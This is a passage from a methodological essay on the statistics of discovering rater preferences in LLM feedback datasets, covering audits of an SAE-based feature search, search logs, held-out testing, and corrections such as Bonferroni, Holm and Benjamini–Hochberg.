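| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16 | 7 | long, reflective essay, +10 | fulfils a harmful request, −34 |
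| Tulu 3 | 19 | 15 | coherent, fluent language, +43 | short, minimal response, −34 |

A dataset can reveal preferences only about things that vary within it. PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed people to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 models, and its features mostly concern style, tone and whether the model engages with the topic. Community Alignment had one model write four answers expressing different values, so its features concern content, such as luxury, tradition or community.

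The features capture much of what determines choices in some datasets and little in others. Movva and colleagues measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case where A won than to one where B won; guessing gives 0.5. On Chatbot Arena, the features reached 0.700 and a trained reward model 0.716. On HH-RLHF, the features reached 0.587 and the reward model 0.789. Correcting for a pool of 32 features loses little statistical power, but on HH-RLHF the pool misses most of what a reward model can predict.

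The features also resemble reasons people give for their choices. In 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment where raters explained their choice in writing, at least one of the pair's four active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

Some of the descriptions are hard to reconcile. On Reddit, concise advice has an effect of +31 points, and "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" has an effect of +29. In PKU-SafeRLHF, two features describe continuous prose without a numbered list, but one has an effect of +1 point and the other −12. Three more features there describe helping with harmful requests, with effects from −21 to −34. Each effect is measured on a column of numbers that the description only approximately describes, so the sixteen named features may represent fewer than sixteen distinct properties.

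### Auditing the choices in that search

Even this well-documented search involves choices that its feature count leaves out, such as how to word each feature. Movva and colleagues write five descriptions of each feature, score each on 300 pairs, and keep the one with the highest fidelity. They correct for the 32 features but apparently not for the 160 descriptions. With 300 pairs, correcting for 160 tests instead of 32 raises the correlation needed for significance from about 0.18 to about 0.21. If none of the descriptions fitted its feature, their correction would leave about a 12% chance that at least one passed, instead of the intended 5%. Choosing the best of five equally good descriptions also raises the reported fidelity by up to 0.06, or less if all five are scored on the same pairs.

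This oversight is minor and doesn't affect the tests of preference, because choosing the wording doesn't involve the raters' choices. The low bar for fidelity is a bigger concern. A description with a correlation of 0.18 accounts for 3% of the variation in its feature, and one at the reported average of 0.33 accounts for 11%. Raising the bar from 0.18 to 0.21 would only increase the minimum from 3% to about 4%.

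Movva and colleagues chose 32 features after trying SAEs with 16, 32, 64 and 128, a total of 240 features per dataset and 1,680 across the seven datasets. On Community Alignment, the SAE with 32 features produced 24 distinct, well-described ones, and the SAE with 128 produced 72. They preferred 32 because larger SAEs had more redundant features and predicted raters' choices no better. Comparing predictions does use the raters' choices, but only to score each SAE's whole set of features, so an individual feature has little chance of being selected by luck.

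Movva and colleagues also retrained the SAE on HH-RLHF with a different random seed and, separately, with a different embedding model, then matched each feature to its nearest counterpart. Most of the examples they print agree closely, but one pairs "does not provide concrete instructions" for a harmful or rude action with a feature about brief replies that lack detail, which is a different claim about what raters like. These checks and the comparison of SAE sizes appear in the version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, but not in the October 2025 preprint, so a count based on the preprint would be smaller.

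The paper uses the raters' choices to select features when it ranks them by the size of their coefficients. To compare their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, Movva and colleagues took the ten features with the largest coefficients in each of five datasets and put each set of ten into one regression. Of these 50 features, 43 were significant, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. When a regression included both the features and the principles, 34 features and 21 principles were significant. The paper describes no separate data for these regressions, so Movva and colleagues apparently used the same choices to rank the features and to test them.

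This selection more than doubles the expected number of false positives, but only to about six, far below the count of 43. The five datasets have 118 usable features between them. If none of them mattered, about six would reach p < 0.05 by chance, and ranking by size would put nearly all six among the 50. Fifty features named in advance would produce 2.5 false positives on average.

The comparison has a weakness that counting can't fix, because the two sets of features are apparently measured differently. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model reads each principle and marks which response fits it, so the regression tests the principle as worded. The SAE features apparently enter the regression as the SAE's own numerical values, which carry information that their descriptions miss. A fairer comparison would have the same annotator mark both sets from their descriptions. The result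 also varies by dataset. On PKU-SafeRLHF, each method had eight significant features, but in the combined regression Inverse Constitutional AI had eight and the SAE had four. Movva and colleagues say that counting significant features is not the only way to judge such methods, and that Inverse Constitutional AI tends to find broader principles.

A second analysis in the paper again takes the ten largest effects from each dataset, puts them into one regression, and finds 47 of 50 significant instead of 43. The paper gives no threshold for either count. In PKU-SafeRLHF all ten are significant, although only seven of the dataset's 16 features passed the corrected tests in which each feature had its own regression. An uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would be the simplest explanation, but it doesn't explain why the Reddit count fell from ten to nine. The exact total matters little, because the analysis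 was meant to choose features for three outside researchers to rate. They found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful.

For the full lists of features, the paper applies a Bonferroni correction within each dataset and counts only the features kept, such as the 22 for Chatbot Arena. Leaving out the ten that the fidelity filter removed is legitimate because the filter doesn't use the raters' choices. Correcting for all 160 features across the seven datasets would raise the cut-off for Chatbot Arena from about 3.0 standard errors to 3.6, which would change the results only for borderline features.

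The worst undercount of tests is in a search for differences between groups of people. For Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues tested whether the effect of each of 31 features varied by age, country, education, gender or politics, which makes 155 tests. They report 17 significant differences after multiplying each p-value by "the number of features tested". That number must be about 31, because one listed p-value is 0.0015 and would not be significant if multiplied by anything above 33. Multiplying by 155 instead makes six of the 17 differences non-significant, including the finding that men and women differ in how much they like responses about well-being and relaxation. The p-values for the other 11 may also be too small, because many raters judged hundreds of pairs and the regression has no term for the individual rater.

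Decisions about which rows to include can also change effect sizes. PRISM's raters ranked four answers at a time, but the regressions compare only the top answer with the bottom one. For Reddit, Movva and colleagues kept a pair only if the preferred comment had at least ten upvotes and twice as many as the other. Both rules reduce noise and probably enlarge effects by removing close calls, so +44 points on PRISM and +19 on Chatbot Arena are not directly comparable. The paper uses tied votes to train the SAE but leaves them out of the regressions.

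Readers can easily overlook how many rows remain after such filtering. The two releases of Chatbot Arena data that the paper combines contain about 240,000 votes. Ten of the 22 features have differences of at least 5 points, and all ten would easily pass the corrected test with even 100,000 pairs, but only seven features pass. That result would fit a regression on roughly 25,000 pairs, which is plausible after removing ties, non-English prompts and questions with objectively correct answers. This estimate is rough because the regression uses the SAE's values and the published differences are rounded. With 25,000 pairs, the −31-point difference for refusals, a feature that separates the responses in 16% of pairs, is about 19 standard errors from zero. The −8-point difference for generic one-sentence refusals, a separate feature found in 4% of pairs, is only about 2.5 standard errors from zero.

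### Keeping a search log

Reconstructing these counts from a finished paper takes work and involves some guessing. Researchers can avoid this by keeping a search log, a dated record of every choice that could have changed the reported result. The table shows what the log should contain, with entries for the example of 200 features and 2,000 comparisons.

| Part of the search | What to record | Entry in the example | Effect on the count |
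|---|---|---|---|
| Features | every candidate, its source, and when and why it was dropped | 240 ideas; 40 dropped because the LLM annotator marked them inconsistently, before anyone saw the choices | 200 |
| Wordings | every description tried and the rule for choosing one | three per feature; the one that best agreed with marks made by hand | none |
| Controls | every regression or adjustment tried | raw win rates only | none |
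| Subgroups | every division of prompts or raters examined | none | none |
| Datasets | every dataset opened, including those with no findings | one | none |
| Stopping rule | when the search ends and when data collection ends | no new features once choices are visible; 2,000 comparisons for each feature | none |

Small changes to these entries would alter the count a lot. If the researcher chose wordings by their win rates, the 200 features would become 600 candidates. If they tried every feature with and without a length control, overall and on five types of prompt, there would be 200 × 2 × 6 = 2,400 possible results. Many of these would overlap, so 2,400 would be an overcount, but overcounting does fairly little harm. For a feature with 2,000 comparisons, Bonferroni's cut-off would rise from a win rate of 54.1% to 54.8%. Undercounting does more harm, because a researcher who made 2,400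 independent tests but corrected for 200 would have a 45% chance of at least one false positive instead of 5%.

The log should include the stopping rule, because checking results early also makes false positives more likely. Suppose the researcher tests a feature after 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000 comparisons, and stops as soon as p is below 0.05. If raters are indifferent to the feature, the chance of a false positive is about 14% instead of 5%. Over 200 such features, the researcher would expect about 28 false positives instead of ten. Ending a search for features when something interesting turns up also makes false positives more likely. The log should show whether the researcher had planned to stop at that point.

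Researchers should log decisions as they make them, because people tend to forget the failures. In an automated search, the program can do most of this by saving every proposal and score, together with the prompt, model version and random seed. A person still has to write down the informal steps, such as reading 50 pairs and noticing that the winners seemed cheerful. Such reading is a good source of ideas, but researchers shouldn't test the ideas on the same 50 pairs, because those pairs have already influenced the search.

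To preregister a study, the researcher commits to part of the log in advance by depositing a dated plan with a registry or other third party before seeing the choices. The plan states the candidates, the tests, the exclusions and the stopping rule. If an automated search has not yet produced candidates, the researcher can register the search procedure instead. For an SAE, the procedure includes the embedding model, the number of features, the seeds, the fidelity threshold and the regression. For a language model, it includes the prompts, the number of proposals and the rule for merging them. The researcher may later depart from the plan but has to identify the departures in the report, and readers can give them less weight.

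A preregistered plan is convincing only if the researcher hadn't seen the data when writing it. HH-RLHF and the Chatbot Arena votes are public, and many researchers already know the main patterns in them, so even a dated plan to test length on HH-RLHF proves little. Preregistration works better when the raters haven't chosen yet or when someone else holds the labels. With a reward model, the researcher can register the plan and then generate new responses to score.

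A reader who has no log of a study's search can still set an upper limit on its size by multiplying the numbers of options the paper mentions and adding a generous allowance for those it doesn't. They can then check which findings remain significant after correcting for that many tests. For *What's In My Human Feedback?*, a harsh count would include all 1,680 features from the SAEs of every size on every dataset, which would put the Bonferroni cut-off at about 4.2 standard errors. The preference against refusals on Chatbot Arena, at roughly 19 standard errors, would pass easily even if the count were a thousand times larger. The result for generic one-sentence refusals, at about 2.5, fails even if the count includes only the 22 features kept for that dataset.

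## Testing the chosen features on data held out from the search

A researcher who doesn't know how many candidates a search covered can still test its results properly by setting part of the data aside before the search starts. This part is the test set, and the search uses only the rest, the discovery set. The researcher then tests the chosen features on the test set, which had no influence on the choice.

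### Why a split works

The statistician David Cox analysed this approach in *A note on data-splitting for the evaluation of significance levels* (1975). One part of the data suggests a hypothesis and the other part tests it. Call the two parts $D_1$ and $D_2$. If they are independent, a researcher who has finished searching $D_1$ has a fixed list of features, and $D_2$ is as new to that list as if someone had written it years earlier. For any feature $j$ on the list that raters don't care about,

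$$\Pr\big(p_j(D_2) \le 0.05 \mid D_1\big) \le 0.05.$$

This holds for every possible $D_1$ and every way of searching it, whether the search covered 200 features or 200,000, and even if it included hunches that nobody logged. The estimates from $D_2$ are also right on average, because the chance variation that raised a feature's rank in $D_1$ does not carry over to $D_2$.

Suppose the researcher with 200 features and 2,000 comparisons for each puts 1,000 of each feature's comparisons in the discovery set and 1,000 in the test set. The standard error of a win rate in either set is 1.58 points. If raters care about none of the features, the strongest feature's win rate in the discovery set will typically be 4.6 points from 50%, for example 54.6%. In the test set, the same feature's expected win rate is 50%, and its observed win rate has a 95% chance of falling between 46.9% and 53.1%.

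A researcher who tests ten of the 200 features on the held-out data has to correct for only those ten tests. With Bonferroni's correction, the significance threshold is 0.05/10 = 0.005.

### Features invented while reading

A second reason to use separate data applies when the features are derived from the text, because the features an analyst finds can then depend on who received the treatment. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, illustrate this with an imagined experiment on four people, two of whom receive a treatment before writing about politics. The first two people would write about candidates' morals if treated and about taxes if not. The other two would write about polarization if treated and about immigration if not. An analyst reads the four texts and creates one category for each topic that appears. If the first two people are treated,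 the analyst finds two topics, morals and immigration. If the first and third are treated, all four topics appear. The analyst measures different things depending on who is treated, so there is no single effect against which to judge whether an estimate is biased.

Preference research has the same problem. A researcher who reads winning responses and notices a warm tone might have noticed concrete examples instead if other raters had made the choices. Once the researcher has settled on a description using only the discovery set, they can use the test set to estimate a well-defined effect, that of a warm tone as the description defines it. Egami and colleagues accept that another discovery set might have led to another description, since two research teams can also notice different things in the same material. They note that defining every category in advance would solve the problem too, but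 would miss ideas that only reading the texts would suggest.

### A worked case with headlines

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) followed this plan in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, using their method HypotheSAEs, a forerunner of the SAE search described earlier. One of their datasets comes from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article and recorded the clicks. For each article, they paired the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates. They used about 8,800 pairs for the search, 1,000 for validation and 4,400 for the final test.

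They trained an SAE on the headlines in the first set, then used a regression that drives most coefficients to zero to pick the 20 features that best predicted clicks. A language model described these features in words, much as in the later search, and a smaller model marked which held-out headlines fitted each description. They then regressed the held-out results on all 20 sets of marks, with a significance threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

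Fifteen of the 20 descriptions passed. Headlines that mentioned being surprised, shocked or unprepared had a win rate 16 points higher than other headlines, and those that asked the reader a question had a win rate 12 points lower. With the same procedure, 15 of 20 descriptions also passed for restaurant reviews, where the outcome was the star rating, and another 15 of 20 for US congressional speeches, where it was the speaker's party. If none of the 60 descriptions had predicted anything, only 0.15 would have passed on average, so luck can't explain the 45 that passed.

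Three rival methods produced 24, 23 and 20 significant descriptions, each out of 60. All four methods were tested with the same annotator and the same held-out data, so this comparison is fairer than the later one with Inverse Constitutional AI.

Because the regression includes all 20 descriptions at once, a description can fail because it overlaps with another, or pass despite having almost no effect when considered alone. "Discusses economic growth" was significant for speeches, although the share of Republican speakers differed by only 1 percentage point between speeches that did and didn't discuss it. The reported effect sizes come from held-out data, but the tables list only the significant descriptions, so some winner's curse remains.

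### What to split: rows, raters or prompts

A random split of rows doesn't give independent halves if the rows are related. If each of several raters judges $m$ comparisons, and two judgements by the same rater have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ comparisons carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 raters, 20 comparisons each and a correlation of 0.1, the 2,000 comparisons are worth 2,000/2.9, or about 690. The standard error of a win rate rises from 1.1 points to 1.9. The 53% win rate for bullet points, which had a p-value of 0.007 when the comparisons were independent, would now have one of about 0.12.

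If the same raters appear in both the discovery and test sets, using a larger standard error still leaves too many false positives. Suppose 100 raters each contribute ten comparisons to each set. People in general are indifferent to all 200 features, but each rater has personal tastes, which don't cancel out exactly across the 100 raters. The remaining imbalance affects both sets, so a feature's two win rates have a correlation of 0.53. The top feature from the discovery set would then reach p < 0.05 in the test set about 30% of the time, even with the correct standard error for clustered ratings. If 50 raters were in the discovery set and the other 50 in the test set, the figure would be 5%.

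Whether to split the data by comparison, rater or prompt depends on the claim. A researcher who only wants to know what the raters in the dataset like can divide each rater's comparisons between the search and test sets, because the tastes those raters share are part of the answer. If the claim is about people or prompts in general, the test set needs people or prompts that weren't in the search set. All turns of one conversation belong in the same set. If raters and prompts both repeat, a strict split puts half of the raters and half of the prompts in each set and discards comparisons that pair a rater from one set with a prompt from the other, which loses about half the data.

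The final test should use the same unit. The simplest way is to calculate one win rate for each rater in the test set and treat those win rates as the observations. Another is the bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times on random resamples of whole raters or whole prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of reward models as filters for training data, assigns whole prompts to two folds and resamples whole prompts for most of its intervals. In one of its datasets, HelpSteer, 26% of the variation in helpfulness ratings lies between prompts, while in HelpSteer's successor, HelpSteer2, the share is close to zero. At 26%, 1,512 ratings, four for each of 378 prompts, would carry about as much information as 850 independent ratings. Comparisons between two responses to the same prompt usually lose less information, because any effect the prompt has on both ratings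 cancels out. Some correlation can remain, since raters may like lists for some prompts and dislike them for others.

### What the split costs

Egami and colleagues suggest splitting the data into equal halves by default. Real features are more likely to reach the shortlist with more discovery data, and more likely to pass the test with more test data. The table shows this trade-off for a feature with a true win rate of 55% among 199 others that don't matter. The researcher tests the ten strongest features from the discovery data and corrects for ten tests.

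| Discovery and test comparisons per feature | Distance from 50% needed in the test, in points | Chance of reaching the top ten | Chance of then passing | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 1,500 | 3.6 | 61% | 86% | 52% |
| 800 and 1,200 | 4.1 | 81% | 74% | 60% |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 4.4 | 88% | 64% | 56% |
| 1,500 and 500 | 6.3 | 97% | 28% | 28% |
| 2,000 for both, corrected for all 200 | 4.1 | not needed | 79% | 79% |

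With the data split into equal halves, a feature needs to be 4.4 points from chance in the test set. Without a split, the researcher would correct for all 200 features but use all 2,000 comparisons, and 4.1 points would be enough. The split also adds the risk that the feature is never selected for testing.

This still holds with a bigger pool. With about 700 candidates, the corrected threshold on the full data also reaches 4.4 points, but the feature would still be found 69% of the time without a split. With a split, it would be found only 49% of the time, because it has to outscore more candidates to reach the top ten. If the researcher knows the number of candidates, correcting for all of them is usually the better choice. A split is worth using when that number is unknown or open-ended, as when a person reads responses for ideas or a language model proposes features after seeing which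 response won.

Clustering makes the loss worse. With 50 raters in the test set and a correlation of 0.1 between comparisons by the same rater, the 1,000 test comparisons give about as much information as 345 independent ones, and a feature has to be 7.6 points from chance.

The researcher can recover some power in two ways. They can plan to test each effect only in the direction found in the discovery set, which lowers the distance from chance that each of ten features needs from 4.4 points to 4.1. Egami and colleagues point out that only the test set has to represent the population of interest, so the researcher could also look for features in an old public dataset and keep all 2,000 new comparisons for the test. That change alone would lower the requirement from 4.4 points to 3.1.

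### Fixing the details and testing once

Before opening the test set, the researcher writes down every choice that could still change a result, including the wording of each feature, the annotator's model version and prompt, the treatment of ties, the controls and the significance threshold. Any checks of the annotator against human marks use discovery or validation data.

The wording matters because a description's effect can differ from that of the SAE feature behind it, and the HypotheSAEs paper proves a limit on the difference. Let $S(Z)$ be the difference in outcome between texts where the SAE feature is active and texts where it isn't, and let $S(\hat Z)$ be the same difference for texts that do or don't fit the description. Then

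$$S(\hat Z) \ge S(Z) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall}, \text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z = 0], \Pr[Z = 0])}.$$

Precision is how often the SAE feature is active when a text fits the description, and recall is how often a text fits the description when the SAE feature is active. Suppose the SAE feature has an effect of 10 points, precision and recall are both 90%, and 90% of texts lack the feature whether judged by the SAE or by the description. Then $\delta$ is 0.1/0.9, or 11 points, which is larger than the SAE feature's effect, so the description could have no effect. A researcher who wants to publish the description should therefore test the annotator's labels for it, as the HypotheSAEs experiments did, and not the SAE's values.

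The search and the test should also measure the same kind of effect. If the final test controls for length but the search doesn't, many of the ten features may be selected only because they accompany long responses. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step of HypotheSAEs to account for variables the researcher names, such as length.

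Egami and colleagues' most important rule is to use the test set only once. They suggest that a survey firm or another outside party hold the data, so that readers can trust that nobody looked at it early. The researcher then reports all ten features, giving each one's estimates from the search data and the test data, with an interval for the test estimate. If a feature fails the test, that is only weak evidence that raters are indifferent to it. With 1,000 test comparisons and a correction for ten tests, a feature with a true win rate of 53% fails 82% of the time.

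### How test data leaks into the search

Duplicates are the most common source of leakage between the search data and the held-out data. Upworthy reused some headlines in several experiments, so splitting by experiment would have put identical headlines on both sides of the split. Movva, Peng and colleagues removed this overlap and recommended that others do the same. In preference data, the same prompt can appear with different responses, and many prompts may come from one template. Researchers should group such prompts before splitting the data, using text similarity to find close paraphrases.

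An SAE can be trained on all the responses, including the held-out ones, without seeing the raters' choices. It then can't fit the chance variation in those choices, so the test remains valid for these responses. But the researcher loses the evidence that the features also describe new text, and a fidelity score calculated on the same text may be too high. With a reward model, the test itself may be invalid, because the only chance variation comes from which texts were sampled, and the SAE has seen those texts. Egami and colleagues don't use the test set even for preprocessing, so they don't have to work out which leaks are harmless.

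*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) instead takes its features from an SAE trained on an outside corpus. This fixes the features before the researcher sees the data, so the researcher can test on all of it. Every SAE feature then counts as a candidate, unless the researcher narrows the list without using the outcomes.

Test data can leak more easily into features proposed by a language model than into SAE features. The model must not see test pairs with the winners marked, because that would give its features the advantage described earlier. The dataset, or papers about it, may also have been in the model's training data. Splitting the dataset afterward can't fix that, so features proposed for a well-known public dataset need a test on newer data.

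### Looking more than once

Some researchers check a feature on the test set, find that it narrowly fails, improve its wording and test it again on the same data. The test set has then influenced the search. Researchers who expect to revise their features need a third set of data, the validation set, which they can use as often as they like while they leave the test set unused.

*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) shows why held-out checks are useful and why repeating them can be a problem. It describes a program that edits a language model's instructions to improve its answers on a 500-question memory test. In one run, an 18-point gain on the questions used to develop the edits shrank to 4 points on held-out questions. But the program kept any edit that didn't lower held-out accuracy, and an edit with no real effect would pass that check at least half the time. The final gain appears to have been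 measured on the same held-out questions, so it may also be slightly exaggerated.

In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to consult held-out data many times. The researcher never sees the held-out data but sends a program questions such as "what is the win rate for bullet points?" The program calculates the answer on both the discovery set and the held-out set. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added to the comparison, it returns the discovery answer, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out answer plus noise, and it stops answering questions after it has done this a fixed number of times. The noise keeps any single row from having much influence on the answers, so the researcher can't gradually fit the features to those rows. The idea comes from differential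 privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing individual records.

In the paper's experiment, the discovery and held-out sets each contained 10,000 cases with 10,000 attributes. An analyst kept attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets and built a classifier from 500 of them. The labels were random, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new cases, but this one appeared to be 63% accurate on the ordinary held-out set. With the protected version of the held-out set, the reported accuracy stayed near 50%.

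This protection needs a lot of data. The threshold in that experiment was 0.04, or 4 percentage points, but it would be nearly 13 points when scaled to a test set of 1,000 comparisons. Suppose a worthless feature had a win rate of 54.6% in the discovery set and 50% in the test set. The 4.6-point gap would be well within the threshold, so the program would return the discovery set's 54.6%. The method suits shared benchmarks with tens of thousands of cases better than it suits the running example.

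A different approach lets the researcher keep collecting evidence and stop at any time. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, use it in POPPER, a system in which language models test a hypothesis that someone supplies, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2". One model proposes tests after seeing only the names and descriptions of the available data, so it can't choose a test because the numbers look favourable. Another model runs each test and reports a p-value. POPPER converts this into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true:

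$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1.$$

POPPER multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted false-positive rate. If each new e-value is valid given the earlier data, the probability that the product ever reaches $1/\alpha$ by chance is at most $\alpha$, however often the researcher checks. In the ZAP70 example, $\alpha$ was 0.1, so the product had to reach 10. The first test had a p-value of 1, which with $\kappa = 0.5$ gives an e-value of 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088 and raised the product to 2.67. The third gave no result, and the published total implies that it counted as another 0.5. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047 and brought the product to 30.8.

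For preference data, each test could be a new batch of comparisons for a feature whose wording is already fixed. This would avoid the false positives that come from stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05, but it requires more evidence. At $\alpha$ = 0.05 and $\kappa$ = 0.5, a single batch would need a p-value of about 0.0006, while two batches could pass together with p-values of 0.01 each.

Huang and colleagues measured POPPER's error rate on shuffled data, where every hypothesis was false. With a permitted rate of 10%, POPPER accepted between 8% and 10% of them in three sets of problems. Combining p-values by Fisher's method, which assumes independent tests, gave rates between 17% and 31%. POPPER's guarantee on the error rate depends on sensible tests. Without a step that rejects irrelevant ones, the rate rose as high as 34%, and with a weaker language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, it reached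 78% on one set. The guarantee also assumes that the hypothesis didn't come from the data used to test it, so POPPER needs held-out data as much as a simple test does.

### When another split gives another answer

Whether a feature passes the held-out test can depend on which comparisons were randomly assigned to each half. In the running example, a feature with a true win rate of 55% passes about 56% of the time. Nakajima's program, run on five random splits of the same 500 questions, produced held-out gains from 1 to 10 percentage points. A researcher who tries several splits and reports the best one is running another search.

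The p-value from a single random split can depend heavily on how the data happened to be divided, which Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann call a "p-value lottery" in *p-Values for High-Dimensional Regression* (2009). They instead split the data many times, say 50, and repeat the selection and the test each time. They multiply each p-value by the number of features tested in that split, and give a feature a p-value of 1 whenever the search doesn't select it. In the simplest version, the final p-value is twice the median across the splits. The doubling keeps the test valid even though the splits share data. If a feature doesn't matter, on average at most 2.5% of splits will give it a p-value below 0.025, so the chance that at least half of them do is at most 5%.

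Ritzwoller and Romano's procedure in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics* (2023) averages results over more and more random splits until a second researcher, using the same data with different splits, would be unlikely to get a noticeably different average. The first researcher chooses how large a difference counts as noticeable and how low a probability counts as unlikely. A stable average still contains all the chance error in the original sample, so averaging over 50 splits of one dataset is not equivalent to running 50 replications.

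Both methods require repeating the search from the beginning, which is easy with a fixed list of 200 features. If a language model writes the feature descriptions, one split may produce "uses bullet points" and another "itemizes its advice", and someone must decide whether these are the same feature. A person who has already read the data can't repeat the search without being influenced by what they read.

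The same difficulty limits swapping the halves. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) compares methods that fit a model on one half of the data, estimate an effect on the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. Swapping lets all the data contribute to the estimate, and averaging works because both halves estimate the same effect. But if a search picks bullet points in one half and a warm tone in the other, the average of their effects has no useful meaning.

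### New prompts for reward models

A researcher studying a reward model rarely needs to divide a small dataset. They can use all the existing data for the search, then collect new prompts, generate responses and score them. The new prompts can't have influenced the SAE or the descriptions, provided the researcher checks for duplicates, and the test set can be as large as the question requires. For an 80% chance of detecting a win rate of 51% among ten tested features, the researcher needs about

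$$n = \frac{0.25\,(2.81 + 0.84)^2}{0.01^2} \approx 33{,}000$$

comparisons in which the feature differs. The value 2.81 is the cut-off for ten tests, and 0.84 provides the 80% chance. For a feature that separates the responses in 16% of pairs, this means generating about 208,000 pairs. The researcher can have the annotator mark the feature first and send only the pairs that differ to the reward model.

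The held-out data must use new prompts, because more responses to a prompt from the search only show how the model scores that prompt. Even 1,000 new questions may provide little more evidence than a handful of unrelated ones if they all come from one template. Testing first on the kind of prompt used in the search, and then on another kind, also helps because a failure on very different material is hard to interpret on its own.

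Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested their main result on held-out news summaries. In HelpSteer, they had found that subtracting each prompt's average score from a reward model's scores made all six models they tested select less helpful responses. For the summaries, they made every choice on a validation set and evaluated the test set once. The quality of the selected summaries fell for five of the six models, and the 95% interval excluded zero for four of those five. For the sixth, ArmoRM, the estimated change was slightly positive, with an interval that included zero. The summaries differed from HelpSteer in both subject and measure of quality, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered for ArmoRM.

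## Correcting for the number of features tested

A researcher who knows how many candidate features a search covered can test all of them on all the data, which usually finds more real features than splitting the data does. Each test then has to meet a stricter threshold than p < 0.05, and the right threshold depends on which kind of error the researcher wants to limit.

### Choosing which error to limit

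Suppose a study declares $R$ features significant and $V$ of them are false positives. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the features declared significant:

$$\text{FWER} = \Pr(V \ge 1), \qquad \text{FDR} = E\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

The FWER is better when even one false claim would be harmful, for example when a developer plans to reverse 1,000 labels because of one feature. The FDR is better for a list that will be followed up, for example by an experiment that edits responses to add or remove each feature. A few false entries would waste some experiments, but an overly strict test would leave real features off the list.

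In the example with 200 features and 2,000 comparisons each, suppose 20 features have a true effect of 3 points and the rest have none. Without a correction, the researcher would find about 15 real features and nine false ones. With the FWER limited to 5%, they would find about three real features and almost never a false one. With the FDR limited to 5%, they would find six or seven real features, with about one false positive in every three searches.

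An FDR of 5% is an average over many searches, so any one list can contain a larger share of false positives. It is also an average over the entries in the list. In this example, about 4.5% of the features declared significant are false, but a feature that only just passes has about a 13% chance of being false. A researcher who bases a paper on one weak entry from the list can't claim a 5% error rate for it.

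### Four corrections applied to one table

The methods are easier to compare on a smaller pool of features. Suppose a researcher tests 32, with 2,000 comparisons each, and ten have p-values below 0.05. All four methods start by sorting the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$.

Bonferroni's method compares every p-value with $0.05/m$, which is 0.00156 here. This keeps the FWER at or below 0.05 no matter how the features are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

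Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, then $0.05/(m-2)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. Suppose $m_0$ of the features don't matter. When the method reaches the first of them, at least $m_0$ features remain, so the limit is at most $0.05/m_0$. The chance that any of the $m_0$ has a p-value that small is at most 5%, so the chance of wrongly selecting any of them is also at most 5%. Holm's method makes no more assumptions than Bonferroni's and never finds fewer features, so it is the better default for tests.

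The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the FDR. It finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

and declares the first $k$ features significant. A feature above its own limit still passes if a weaker one further down the table meets its limit. The reasoning is that if no feature mattered, about $m \times p_{(k)}$ p-values would be at or below $p_{(k)}$ by chance. The rule requires this number to be at most 5% of the $k$ features found. As *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* notes, the method is somewhat stricter than it needs to be, because with independent features the actual FDR is 5% multiplied by the share of features that don't matter.

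The Benjamini–Yekutieli method divides each Benjamini–Hochberg limit by $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1m$, which is 4.06 for 32 features. These stricter limits make its guarantee hold however the features are related.

| Rank | Distance from 50%, in points | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 0.00001 | 0.00156 | 0.00156 | 0.0016 | 0.00039 |
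| 2 | 4.0 | 0.0004 | 0.00156 | 0.00161 | 0.0031 | 0.00077 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 0.0013 | 0.00156 | 0.00167 | 0.0047 | 0.00116 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.0017 | 0.00156 | 0.00172 | 0.0063 | 0.00154 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.0048 | 0.00156 | 0.00179 | 0.0078 | 0.00193 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 0.0060 | 0.00156 | 0.00185 | 0.0094 | 0.00231 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 0.012 | 0.00156 | 0.00192 | 0.0109 | 0.00270 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 0.020 | 0.00156 | 0.00200 | 0.0125 | 0.00308 |
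| 9 | 2.4 | 0.031 | 0.00156 | 0.00208 | 0.0141 | 0.00347 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.045 | 0.00156 | 0.00217 | 0.0156 | 0.00385 |
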